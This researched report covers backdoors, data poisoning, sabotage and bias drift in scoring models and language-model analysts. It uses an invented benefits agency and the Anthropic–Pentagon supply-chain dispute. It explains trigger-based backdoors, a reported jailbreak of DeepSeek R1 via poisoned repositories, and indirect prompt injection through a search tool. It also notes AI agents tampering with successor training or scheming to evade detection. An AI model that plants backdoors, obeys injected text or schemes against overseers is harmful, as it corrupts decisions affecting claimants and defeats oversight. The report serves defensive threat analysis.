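# Backdoors, sabotage and bias drift in government and enterprise data-analytic systems

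## What these systems are and how they can be corrupted

A data-analytic system turns records into scores, rankings, estimates or reports that people use to make decisions. Benefit agencies use these systems to choose which claims to check, insurers use them to set premiums, and intelligence services use them to summarize more text than their staff could read. The term *analytic system* covers the data, models, software and people involved, because any of them can fail.

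Some failures, including backdoors, sabotage and bias drift, are hard to see from inside the organisation. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model. Sabotage is deliberate damage to the data, the model or the running service. Bias drift is a change over time, usually unintended, in how the system treats different groups.

### From records to a decision

Most systems that judge individual cases contain a *scoring model*, which gives each record a number or a class, such as a probability of fraud. Developers start with source records such as application forms, payment histories and bank details. Software turns each record into a row of a table whose columns are *features*, such as the number of earlier claims or the days since the last change of address. Each past record also needs a *label*, the answer the model should learn to predict, such as whether an investigator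 found fraud. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and testers try it on past records held back from training. The organisation then runs the model on new records, whose answers nobody knows yet, and people act on the scores.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model of this kind to estimate the probability that a request for a benefit advance is fraudulent. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can request an advance before their first payment. According to DWP's public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the features come from the characteristics of the claim and the labels from the outcomes of past advances. High-risk requests go to an employee, mixed with control cases, and the employee decides whether to pay. The employee does not see a risk rating or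 learn that the model made the referral. The department retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities.

DWP withholds the number of requests it scores. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts it at almost a million a year. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's top civil servant, told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, from around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected. He credited the department's controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud indirectly. If both figures are right, staff rejected well under one request in a hundred on this basis, which greatly affects what an accuracy test can reveal.

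The labels can also be wrong. DWP's fairness assessment of the same model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when a human decision maker refused payment, but that decision may have been mistaken. A model trained on such labels learns the decision makers' habits.

Firms build scoring models for their own purposes. Zillow, an American property site, publishes computed estimates of home values. The natural label for its model is the sale price, which is harder to dispute than a finding of fraud.

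A *language-model analyst* is a large language model that staff use to query data, summarise documents or draft assessments. Usually a supplier, rather than the organisation using it, trains the model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, so that it learns to predict what text comes next. Further training, called fine-tuning, shapes how it answers. The organisation then connects the model to its own files. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to the user's question and passes them to the model, which writes its answer from both. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes that this method lets an organisation change the knowledge available to the model without retraining it. Anyone who can add a document to the files can therefore also change the answer. A human analyst then reads the draft and decides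 what to pass on.

The CIA built a tool of this sort, called Osiris, to summarise openly available material for American intelligence analysts. In 2023, Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant that answers questions from the bank's own research. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

### An invented benefits agency

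Real agencies publish too little for a worked example, so the calculations from here on use an invented agency with made-up figures. Each month it scores 100,000 claims, 70,000 from people in group A and 30,000 from group B, and sends the 2,000 with the highest scores to investigators. Every quarter it retrains its model on 500,000 past claims. The arithmetic is the same whether the groups are age bands, nationalities or regions.

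### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Information security protects three properties: confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and it is breached when a thief copies the invented agency's claims file. Availability means that the service runs when people need it, and an attacker breaches it by flooding the scoring service until it stops. Integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted. A clerk who arranges for fifty fraudulent claims to score low breaches integrity, but no data leak and the service keeps running, so nothing prompts anyone to look.

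Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. Outages cost suppliers revenue, so suppliers already have a commercial reason to prevent them, and a framework already exists for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They write about the most advanced general-purpose models, but their argument seems to apply at least as well to a fraud-detection model in a benefits agency, because claimants cannot switch to another agency.

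Bias drift fits this scheme badly. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, but bias drift is a gradual change that nobody made, so it is neither a secret modification nor an unauthorised one. An agency could therefore satisfy a security auditor on all three properties while its mistakes fell more and more heavily on group B.

### Backdoors, sabotage and drift

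A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*. For a language model, the trigger might be a phrase or a date. For the invented agency, it might be a combination of field values that honest claimants almost never produce, such as a rent ending in 37 pence, a particular bank branch and a blank second telephone number. The combination has to be rare because, according to NIST, a trigger that appeared in normal operation would disturb the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. An attacker measures a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the output the attacker chose. If 47 of 50 claims with the trigger score low as intended, the rate is 94%.

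*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Planting a backdoor is one use of it. In the example above, an attacker could slip claims with the trigger and the label "honest" into the 500,000 that the agency trains on. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker would then have to submit new claims with the same trigger. NIST observes that a backdoor attack that relies on poisoning requires access to both the training data and the later inputs, though an attacker with access to the model's parameters or training code can plant a backdoor without touching the data. Attackers can also poison public data. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, after which users could get round the model's safety guardrails.

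*Sabotage* is deliberate damage to a system's data, model or operation by an insider or outsider. It makes the system do its job worse, whereas a backdoored model works as its owner intends in nearly every case and benefits someone else in a few. Banerjee and Aarne use *sabotage* more narrowly, for attacks that degrade a model's capabilities, and consider such attacks relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance. That is plausible for broad damage to a model that its developer tests constantly, but less so when the damage affects only one office's claims or the saboteur has altered the outcome records used in the test.

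Drift can occur without an attacker. *Data drift* is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs, such as when a factory closes and the invented agency receives many more claims from people in their fifties. *Concept drift* is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. For example, if fraudsters stop using newly opened bank accounts, a new account is no longer strong evidence of fraud. *Bias drift*, which many papers call fairness drift, is a change over time in how the system's outputs or errors differ between groups. Data drift, concept drift and ordinary retraining can each cause it.

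One measurement of bias cannot establish drift. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 that found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The assessment published in 2025 covers age, nationality, couple claims and reported illness. Because the two assessments cover different sets of characteristics, they are a poor basis for measuring change over time. The earlier one became public only because DWP released it to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information rules, which suggests that people outside the department are poorly placed to notice drift.

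| | Backdoor | Sabotage | Bias drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate and concealed | Deliberate, concealed or open | Usually none |
| Speed | In place when the model goes live; acts only when the trigger arrives | From minutes (an outage) to months (slow tampering with records) | Gradual, or sudden after a retraining |
| Who notices | Often nobody, unless a tester hunts for triggers or an investigator meets an odd case | Operators, if the damage is broad; perhaps nobody, if it is narrow | Affected people, campaigners, and analysts who split results by group |
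| What an ordinary accuracy test finds | Normal results, since the test data lack the trigger | A drop if the damage is broad; little if it is narrow or the test labels are false too | Often no change, since errors can move between groups |

### Two measures of bias

The simplest measure compares how often the system selects people from each group. The *flag rate* of a group is the number of its claims that the system flags for scrutiny, divided by the number of its claims. Then:

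flag-rate gap = flag rate of B − flag rate of A

The *equalised odds difference* takes account of who deserved the flag. It needs two rates for each group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest claims that it flags. The measure is the larger of the two gaps, whichever group is ahead:

equalised odds difference = max( |TPR of A − TPR of B| , |FPR of A − FPR of B| )

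Suppose that 3% of claims in each group are fraudulent, and that one month at the invented agency turns out like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Flagged claims | 1,190 | 810 | 2,000 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 840 | 450 | 1,290 |
| Flagged but honest | 350 | 360 | 710 |
| Flag rate | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
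| True positive rate | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 0.52% | 1.24% | 0.73% |

The flag-rate gap is 2.7 − 1.7 = 1.0 percentage point. The gap in true positive rates is 10 points and the gap in false positive rates is about 0.7 points, so the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the two, is 10 points. It comes entirely from the fraudulent claims. An honest person in group B is 2.4 times as likely as an honest person in group A to face an investigator, but the equalised odds difference does not reflect this, because false positive rates are tiny in any system that flags only 2% of claims. Anyone using the measure on such a system should also read the two gaps separately.

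DWP reports ratios instead of differences, and treats a ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. The ratio of the invented agency's flag rates is 1.59. In the real figures for 2024–25, the model scored requests from non-UK nationals as high-risk 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, while staff refused payment on referred requests about equally often in both groups. Requests that staff later approved were therefore also delayed more than twice as often for non-UK nationals, although the median delay was one day. For people aged 55 to 65 the ratio was 2.80, and their referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44. DWP judged it reasonable to keep using the model and committed to retraining it.

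This kind of gap can arise without a nationality column in the data, because other features can correlate with nationality. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, accepted, on evidence too sensitive to publish, the department's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Both the assurance and the ratios may well be right, because the assurance is about the model's inputs and the ratios measure its results.

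Calculating the equalised odds difference also requires the number of frauds among uninvestigated claims, which agencies seldom have. Schofield writes that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. DWP does send a random sample of low-risk requests to its decision makers, which would allow a rough estimate. Calculating the flag-rate gap requires no such sample, only a reliable record of who belongs to which group.

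### Why the three risks belong together

In the month above, the invented agency's model misclassifies 2,420 claims, flagging 710 honest ones and missing 1,710 fraudulent ones. Its accuracy is 97.58%, but a model that flagged no claims would still reach 97%. Accuracy is too coarse a measure here to reliably reveal any of the three risks.

If a backdoor lets through fifty fraudulent claims a month, at worst the agency misses fifty frauds it would have caught and investigates fifty honest people instead. Accuracy then falls from 97.58% to 97.48%, a drop small enough to pass for ordinary monthly variation, and on test data without the trigger it does not fall at all. If a retraining instead moves a hundred mistaken flags from group A to group B, the total number of errors and the accuracy stay the same, but an honest person in group B is now 4.3 times as likely to be flagged as one in group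 A. The flag-rate gap rises to about 1.5 points, but the equalised odds difference stays the same because the true positive rates have not changed. An official who sabotages the system by changing one office's fraud findings to "honest" corrupts both the training labels and the test labels, so the retrained model will agree closely with the falsified record.

The risks also look similar from the outside. Poisoned labels that raise group B's scores produce the same group figures as bias drift. A backdoor in regular use looks like concept drift, as if fraudsters had found a new method. A supplier's switch from miles to kilometres, which NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists among the innocent causes of data drift, can ruin a model's scores overnight and look like an attack.

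Mistaking drift for tampering, or the reverse, is harmful because the remedies conflict. Organisations usually respond to drift by retraining the model on recent records, but if someone has poisoned those records, the new model will be corrupted too. When they suspect tampering, they usually freeze the model and restrict access to it, which leaves it further out of date each month if the cause was drift. Many organisations also split the monitoring between security staff, who watch for intruders, a separate team that tracks accuracy, and someone else who receives the group figures once a year.

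## Working out who could corrupt a system, and where

Security staff, modellers and the people who read the group figures each know part of how a system could go wrong. A threat map puts what they know on one sheet. Each row is a place where somebody could alter the system, and the columns record who can reach it, what they would gain by changing it and what trace the change would leave.

### Drawing the map

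The simplest way to find where someone could corrupt a claims-checking system is to follow one record from the claim form to the investigator's finding, which becomes a label for the next retraining. Someone could change the source data, the labels, the code, the stored model, the outputs or the settings, such as a rule that exempts certain claims from checks. If the system uses a language model as an analyst, someone could also change the documents it searches or its standing instructions.

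The mapper then lists everyone who can write to each of these, working from actual accounts and permissions because job titles mislead. The list includes contractors, suppliers who send updates, members of the public who fill in forms, and strangers further up the supply chain. In a survey for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of practitioners said they took models from third parties and fine-tuned them. Anyone who had tampered with one of those models beforehand would have reached the practitioner's system without breaking into it.

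People tend to decide too quickly what someone would gain from corrupting a system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners how relevant various attacks were. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not touch their data (14 replies), and eight replies expressed doubt that any attacker would bother. Yet one respondent described employees of a partner firm who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. These employees already had access, and anyone considering only thieves and spies would have missed their motive.

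In the last column, the mapper notes what record a change would leave, who reads that record, and whether the person making the change could also edit the record. An altered model file has a different *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so anyone who kept the old hash can detect the change by comparing the two. But when an investigator falsely enters "honest" on his own case, the entry looks exactly like a true one.

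### Kinds of attack and attacker

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on models by their purpose. *Model sabotage* makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. *Model subversion* makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests, and it comes in three forms:

- **Systematic ideological bias** is a political slant that runs through the model's answers, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. It worries Banerjee and Aarne least, because evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics again and again, although people will dispute what counts as neutral.
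- **Basic backdoors** wait for a trigger, so the same questioning can easily miss them. They are already technically feasible.
- **Secret loyalties** need no trigger. The model schemes for the attacker across many situations and adapts to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the gravest long-term threat, though they judged that models at the time of writing lacked the ability and might soon acquire it.

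The framework needs some adjustment for scoring models. A fraud model that turns forty columns into one number cannot scheme, so secret loyalties are a concern only for language models used as analysts. But systematic bias may be harder to recognise as an attack in a scoring model than in a chatbot, because a deliberate tilt against one group can be mistaken for bias drift.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have strategic motives, large budgets and a history of attacking industrial control systems, and their main deterrent is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if caught. Insiders are moderately likely attackers. The threat of prosecution deters them, but they have legitimate access and know what the monitoring misses. Senior executives need particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls. Terrorist groups are also moderately likely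 to try, but less likely to succeed, because small budgets and limited skills push them towards crude poisoning of public data.

The remaining actor on the list is a misaligned AI agent, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to become possible as capabilities grow. A coding agent with permission to change the training code belongs in the column of those who can reach it, alongside the contractors, and the mapper can list it there without settling how likely tampering is.

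Most attackers will probably work through training data. Anyone can plant text on the public web, but they cannot tell whether it will survive the developer's filters. Poisoning the private data used for fine-tuning usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first. A benefits agency does not train its scoring model on web data, so outsiders have to corrupt the model through the claims they file or through a supplier.

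### When a score is worth money

Criminals are not on the list. Banerjee and Aarne argue that corrupting a model earns little compared with stealing its weights or holding a company to ransom, and is not worth the technical effort. They consider one scheme that could make money, in which an attacker buys shares and then poisons a model that investors consult so that it favours those shares. They think this would rarely be profitable, because the attacker could not predict how much the model would influence trades, would have to time the purchases, and might attract a regulator's attention.

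That argument is about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and I don't think it applies to fraud, credit or insurance scoring, where the output affects payments more directly. An insurance claim with a low fraud score gets paid, so someone who corrupts the scoring can profit without having to predict a market or time a trade.

A backdoor at the invented agency would be worth roughly £1.1 million a year to a ring that files 50 fraudulent claims a month, each worth £5,000. The honest model flags 43% of fraudulent claims, so the ring already collects on 28 or 29 of them a month, even if investigators catch every fraud they are sent. A backdoor with an attack success rate of 94% would raise that to at least 47, a gain of about 18 payments a month. For a claimant acting alone, the backdoor would raise the chance of payment from 57% to 94%, which is worth £1,850 on one claim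 and would not justify the effort.

The people to worry about are those who submit many cases: fraud rings, loan brokers paid by commission, and repair garages that handle insurance claims, along with staff who sell them favours. A broker who fills in hundreds of applications can put the same odd combination of values in each with no extra effort. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, includes cybercriminals and corporate competitors among the plausible attackers, partly because poisoning is often less demanding than a conventional break-in.

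Something similar has already happened to spam filters, where the sender also profits from a favourable classification. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who gradually shifted what Gmail's filter treated as unwanted mail, without needing a hidden trigger. A criminal who wants a claim paid will also look for the cheapest method, and bribing someone to add an exemption costs less than building a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne's claim is therefore wrong about motive in the case of scoring systems, although they may still be right that few criminals will choose the most technical method.

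### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have shown repeatedly that backdoors work. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a poisoned language model that misclassified security alerts. Reese and colleagues recount the PoisonGPT demonstration, in which researchers offered a tampered model under a name that users could mistake for a trusted one. They also recount a way to tamper with public training sets that are spread over many web domains. An attacker who buys an expired domain controls whatever developers later download from it.

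Confirmed attacks are much harder to find. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors. In the programme's closing report, Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". The programme's detectors found no coordinated attack on a widely used system when run on models from public repositories, though the report adds that this does not guarantee safety.

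Attackers do put malicious code in model files, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from a backdoor in the model itself. Malware in a file can run as soon as somebody loads the model, and ordinary scanning tools are the first defence against it. A backdoor consists of learned weights, so it contains no code for a scanner to find. When the security firm Protect AI scanned more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, it found 3,354 (0.8%) that used functions able to run arbitrary code. That count covers files that could do harm, whether or not anyone meant them to, and does not measure learned backdoors.

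Lists of cases need the same care. Of the four "real-world" cases that Hershkovitz presents, one is a research study on poisoned data for dosing the drug warfarin. Another is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, but Hershkovitz says only that this material may later enter training data. The clearest real event happened in 2016, when users quickly and publicly taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse.

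### How well documented is the DeepSeek R1 case?

Banerjee and Aarne treat Pliny the Liberator's reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1 as proof that such attacks are already happening. Their source is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). The post appeared on the site of 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty scheme for AI models and markets a security scanner.

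Pliny the Liberator kept a public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get models past their safety rules) for more than 25 models. The prompt used on R1 named him, asked the model to look up what he says about "liberating" AI systems and told it to do the same to itself. R1 complied even though it had no live internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that it must have learned the jailbreak from the repository during training, and treat the prompt's success as confirmation.

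If R1 recognised the name offline, its training data probably contained something about Pliny, but the evidence does not show that this text caused the model to drop its safeguards. R1 may just have been easy to jailbreak. The post reports no search of the training data and no trial of the same prompt on a model that had not been trained on the repository. A simple test would have been to replace Pliny's name with an invented one and count how often the prompt still worked. An unchanged success rate would have shown that the name was not acting as a trigger.

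In a related case from about the same time, Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene lyrics. Some observers blamed poisoned training data, but according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny himself said that the attack worked through the model's search tool, which fetched text he had seeded online months before. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it retrieves, without any change to its weights being needed. It is still plausible that the R1 case was real poisoning, since Pliny plainly meant his text to spread, but nobody seems to have verified this independently.

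A second suspicion about DeepSeek R1 comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which reported that the model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. When the prompt placed an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose by almost half, to 27.2%. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz could not reproduce the effect. That failure is also weak evidence, because CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and in one of the attempts the grader marked about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without trigger words, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate.

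Even a confirmed effect would not show that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans" on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these much like planted triggers.

### Surveys, databases and the lack of known cases

Published estimates of how often attacks happen range from about one in a hundred to three in four, mostly because they measure different things. The consultancy Kroll reports that 76% of businesses had a security incident "involving AI applications or models" in two years, a description that could cover a leaked password. In a poll by IO, a security and compliance company, 26% of 3,000 security leaders said they had suffered data poisoning (Infosecurity Magazine, *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*).

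Grosse and colleagues asked their respondents to describe what had happened, and the answers make the higher figures look doubtful. At first 17.3% said somebody had circumvented their AI systems. Only five people then described an attack on machine learning, and two of those attacks, or 1.4% of the sample, were poisoning. Others described data breaches, botnets or thieves using the firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine replies were too vague to classify, but even if all nine were poisoning, the share would be only 8%. The survey is from 2022 and its sample is small, so today's rate could well be higher, but I would trust it over a poll that counts each "yes" without asking what happened.

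Incident databases do not settle who could corrupt a system, or where, because their entries depend on what the press covers. For example, the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) is an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary. The event it records is a security company's survey, largely about attackers who use AI to deceive people.

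What does the shortage of confirmed backdoors show, then? Suppose that testers examine *n* models with a method that detects a backdoor, where there is one, with probability *d*, and that they find none. If *p* is the true share of backdoored models, the chance of finding none is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that the result leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

After a thousand clean results, the limit would be 0.3% for a method that catches every backdoor, 3% for one that catches one in ten, and 30%, too high to be useful, for one that catches one in a hundred. *d* may be very low for large language models, for which Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible. The formula also assumes that the tested models resemble the one in question, which may not hold for a private fraud-detection model that has never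 been in a public repository.

Victims can't be counted on to report attacks either, and a person whose fraudulent claim was approved will not complain. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* (2026) concerns attacks that use AI, which ought to be easier to notice than a change inside a model. The lack of known cases is therefore fair evidence against frequent, clumsy attacks that break things, but poor evidence against narrow ones that pay somebody a little each month.

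### The invented agency's five most exposed points

Suppose the invented agency employs 60 investigators, three data scientists and a software contractor, and rents a language-model analyst to summarise claim files for the investigators. The ranking below is a judgement based on how much access each party has, what it could gain and how much trace it would leave. Multiplying scores for these factors would make the ranking look more exact than it is.

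| Rank | Point | Who can reach it | What they gain | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Findings that become labels | Investigators, data-entry clerks, database administrators | Cover for an accomplice now, and a model that learns to pass similar claims | An ordinary-looking entry that only a second investigation would contradict |
| 2 | Exemption rules and the monthly referral list | Managers and system administrators | Immediate escape from a check, with no technical skill | A mismatch between scores and list, if somebody compares them |
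| 3 | Claim forms and attached documents | Every claimant, adviser and fraud ring | A low score, or a favourable summary | A submission on file that resembles thousands of others |
| 4 | Feature software, training code and the stored model | Data scientists, the contractor | A lasting backdoor that they could sell | An entry in the version history, or a changed hash |
| 5 | The supplier's language model | The supplier's staff, or a state that has broken into the supplier | Influence over many customers at once | Probably nothing that the agency can see |

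Investigators' findings come first because the model depends heavily on so few of them. If the 500,000 training claims are the last five months' claims, investigators have looked at only 10,000 of them. The agency presumably labels the other 490,000 "honest" without checking them. A dishonest investigator is therefore changing one of the few labels based on evidence, and the same false label may also be in the test data.

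Claimants can influence the labels too, but less easily. If all of a fraud ring's claims shared an unusual mark, investigators would find fraud in 43% of them, compared with 1.3% of all claims, so the next retraining would teach the model to flag the mark. To prevent this, the ring would first have to file many genuine claims with the mark, or find an investigator willing to clear the false ones. Claimants could more easily exploit attached documents, because a sentence addressed to the language-model analyst could bias its summary the same day.

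I rank the scoring model's code and weights fourth, although most research on backdoors concentrates there, because few people can access them and a change should leave a record. If the agency kept no version history and let the contractor install his own updates, I would rank them second.

An intelligence service would rank the same points differently, putting the supplier's model and the documents fed to that model first. Its reports don't determine anyone's payments, and its most likely opponent is a foreign state with the money and patience to work through a supplier.

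## Choosing a supplier and limiting what it can change

What the supplier of a language model can do to it after the sale depends largely on where the model runs.

### Three ways to buy a model

Many customers send requests over a network to a language model that runs on computers the supplier controls. The supplier can close the customer's account. It can also replace the model or add a filter, and the customer may notice only that the answers have changed. The supplier also receives whatever the customer sends, which would include the invented agency's claim files.

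A customer that handles secret information can host the model on its own servers or on servers that a cloud company runs for it. Once the supplier has delivered a copy, it can reach that copy only if someone has left a connection open for maintenance or monitoring. The supplier still trains the next version and can forbid some uses in the contract.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A customer with a copy can examine it, retrain it and run it for as long as it likes, and nobody outside can switch it off. But the customer has to do its own maintenance and may have nobody to call when something goes wrong.

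| | Network access | Customer's own environment | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update it | The supplier, at any time unless the contract fixes a version | The supplier offers a version and the customer installs it | The customer |
| Who can restrict it | The supplier, by training, filters or account rules | The supplier, by training before delivery and by contract | The developer, by training before release and by licence; the customer can retrain |
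| Who can withdraw it | The supplier, at once | The customer; the supplier can end support or the licence | Nobody but the customer |
| What the customer can inspect | Answers only | Answers and logs, seldom weights | Weights, but rarely the training data |

A backdoor planted before delivery survives under all three arrangements. The same arrangements are available for scoring models, but the contract's label for one can misrepresent how much control the supplier has. If the invented agency lets its software contractor log in and install updates unsupervised, the contractor has much the same power as a network supplier, even though the model is on the agency's own servers.

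### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two American courts had to decide whether Anthropic was a sabotage risk. The American company supplied its language model, Claude, to the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and openly limited how the model could be used.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Anthropic delivered the model to the department or to a main contractor. It could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a delivered model. The usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these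 prohibitions were contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The department had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The department answered that the government decides how its forces use lawful tools, and that no vendor should hold a veto.

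Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, raised a more practical concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. If his account is accurate, a commander could not have known in advance whether the company would grant the exception. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

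On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal designations were dated 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

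### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes with similar definitions of a supply-chain risk. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, it is the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" the product. According to Lawfare, a site on national-security law, § 3252 applies to Defense Department contracts and FASCSA potentially to all federal contracts. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power, in September 2025.

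*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under FASCSA go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in California.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against the § 3252 designation on 27 August. She found that the designation breached the statute, punished Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair hearing. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors.

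In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer that is critical of the result, explains the majority's reasoning in detail.

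| | California court, § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to sabotage | The law requires a risk of hostile, covert action, and the record gave no reason to expect one | The law requires no finding of malice |
| Access after deployment | Anthropic had none | Anthropic did not need it, because it trained the model |
| Power over future versions | Any AI supplier has it, and the department tests and approves each version | It showed that Anthropic could influence the model |
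| Openly stated limits | Contract terms are not sabotage | Restrictions and an unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in operations |

### Weighing the two rulings

The only analysis behind the § 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government's file did not explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic's employees testified that the company had no access that would let it interfere during an operation, and the government offered no evidence against them. Michael repeated the claim about interference in a declaration he signed on 17 March, but left it out of one he signed a week later.

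The government then argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivering a new version. This is technically a much better argument, because a supplier that trains the model decides what goes into it, however the finished copy is hosted.

Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with a baseline. The government gave her no evidence that this testing was inadequate. Her finding was based on what the parties proved in court, and it is weak evidence that such tests would catch a backdoor that waits for a trigger. A better-prepared government might have disputed that the testing was adequate, but it would still have had to explain why Anthropic was more dangerous than its competitors, because it conceded that Claude was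 no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The government said it could no longer trust Anthropic. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same hearing, Katsas suggested that the model was unpredictable even without any "kill switch". In his majority opinion, quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), he wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work.

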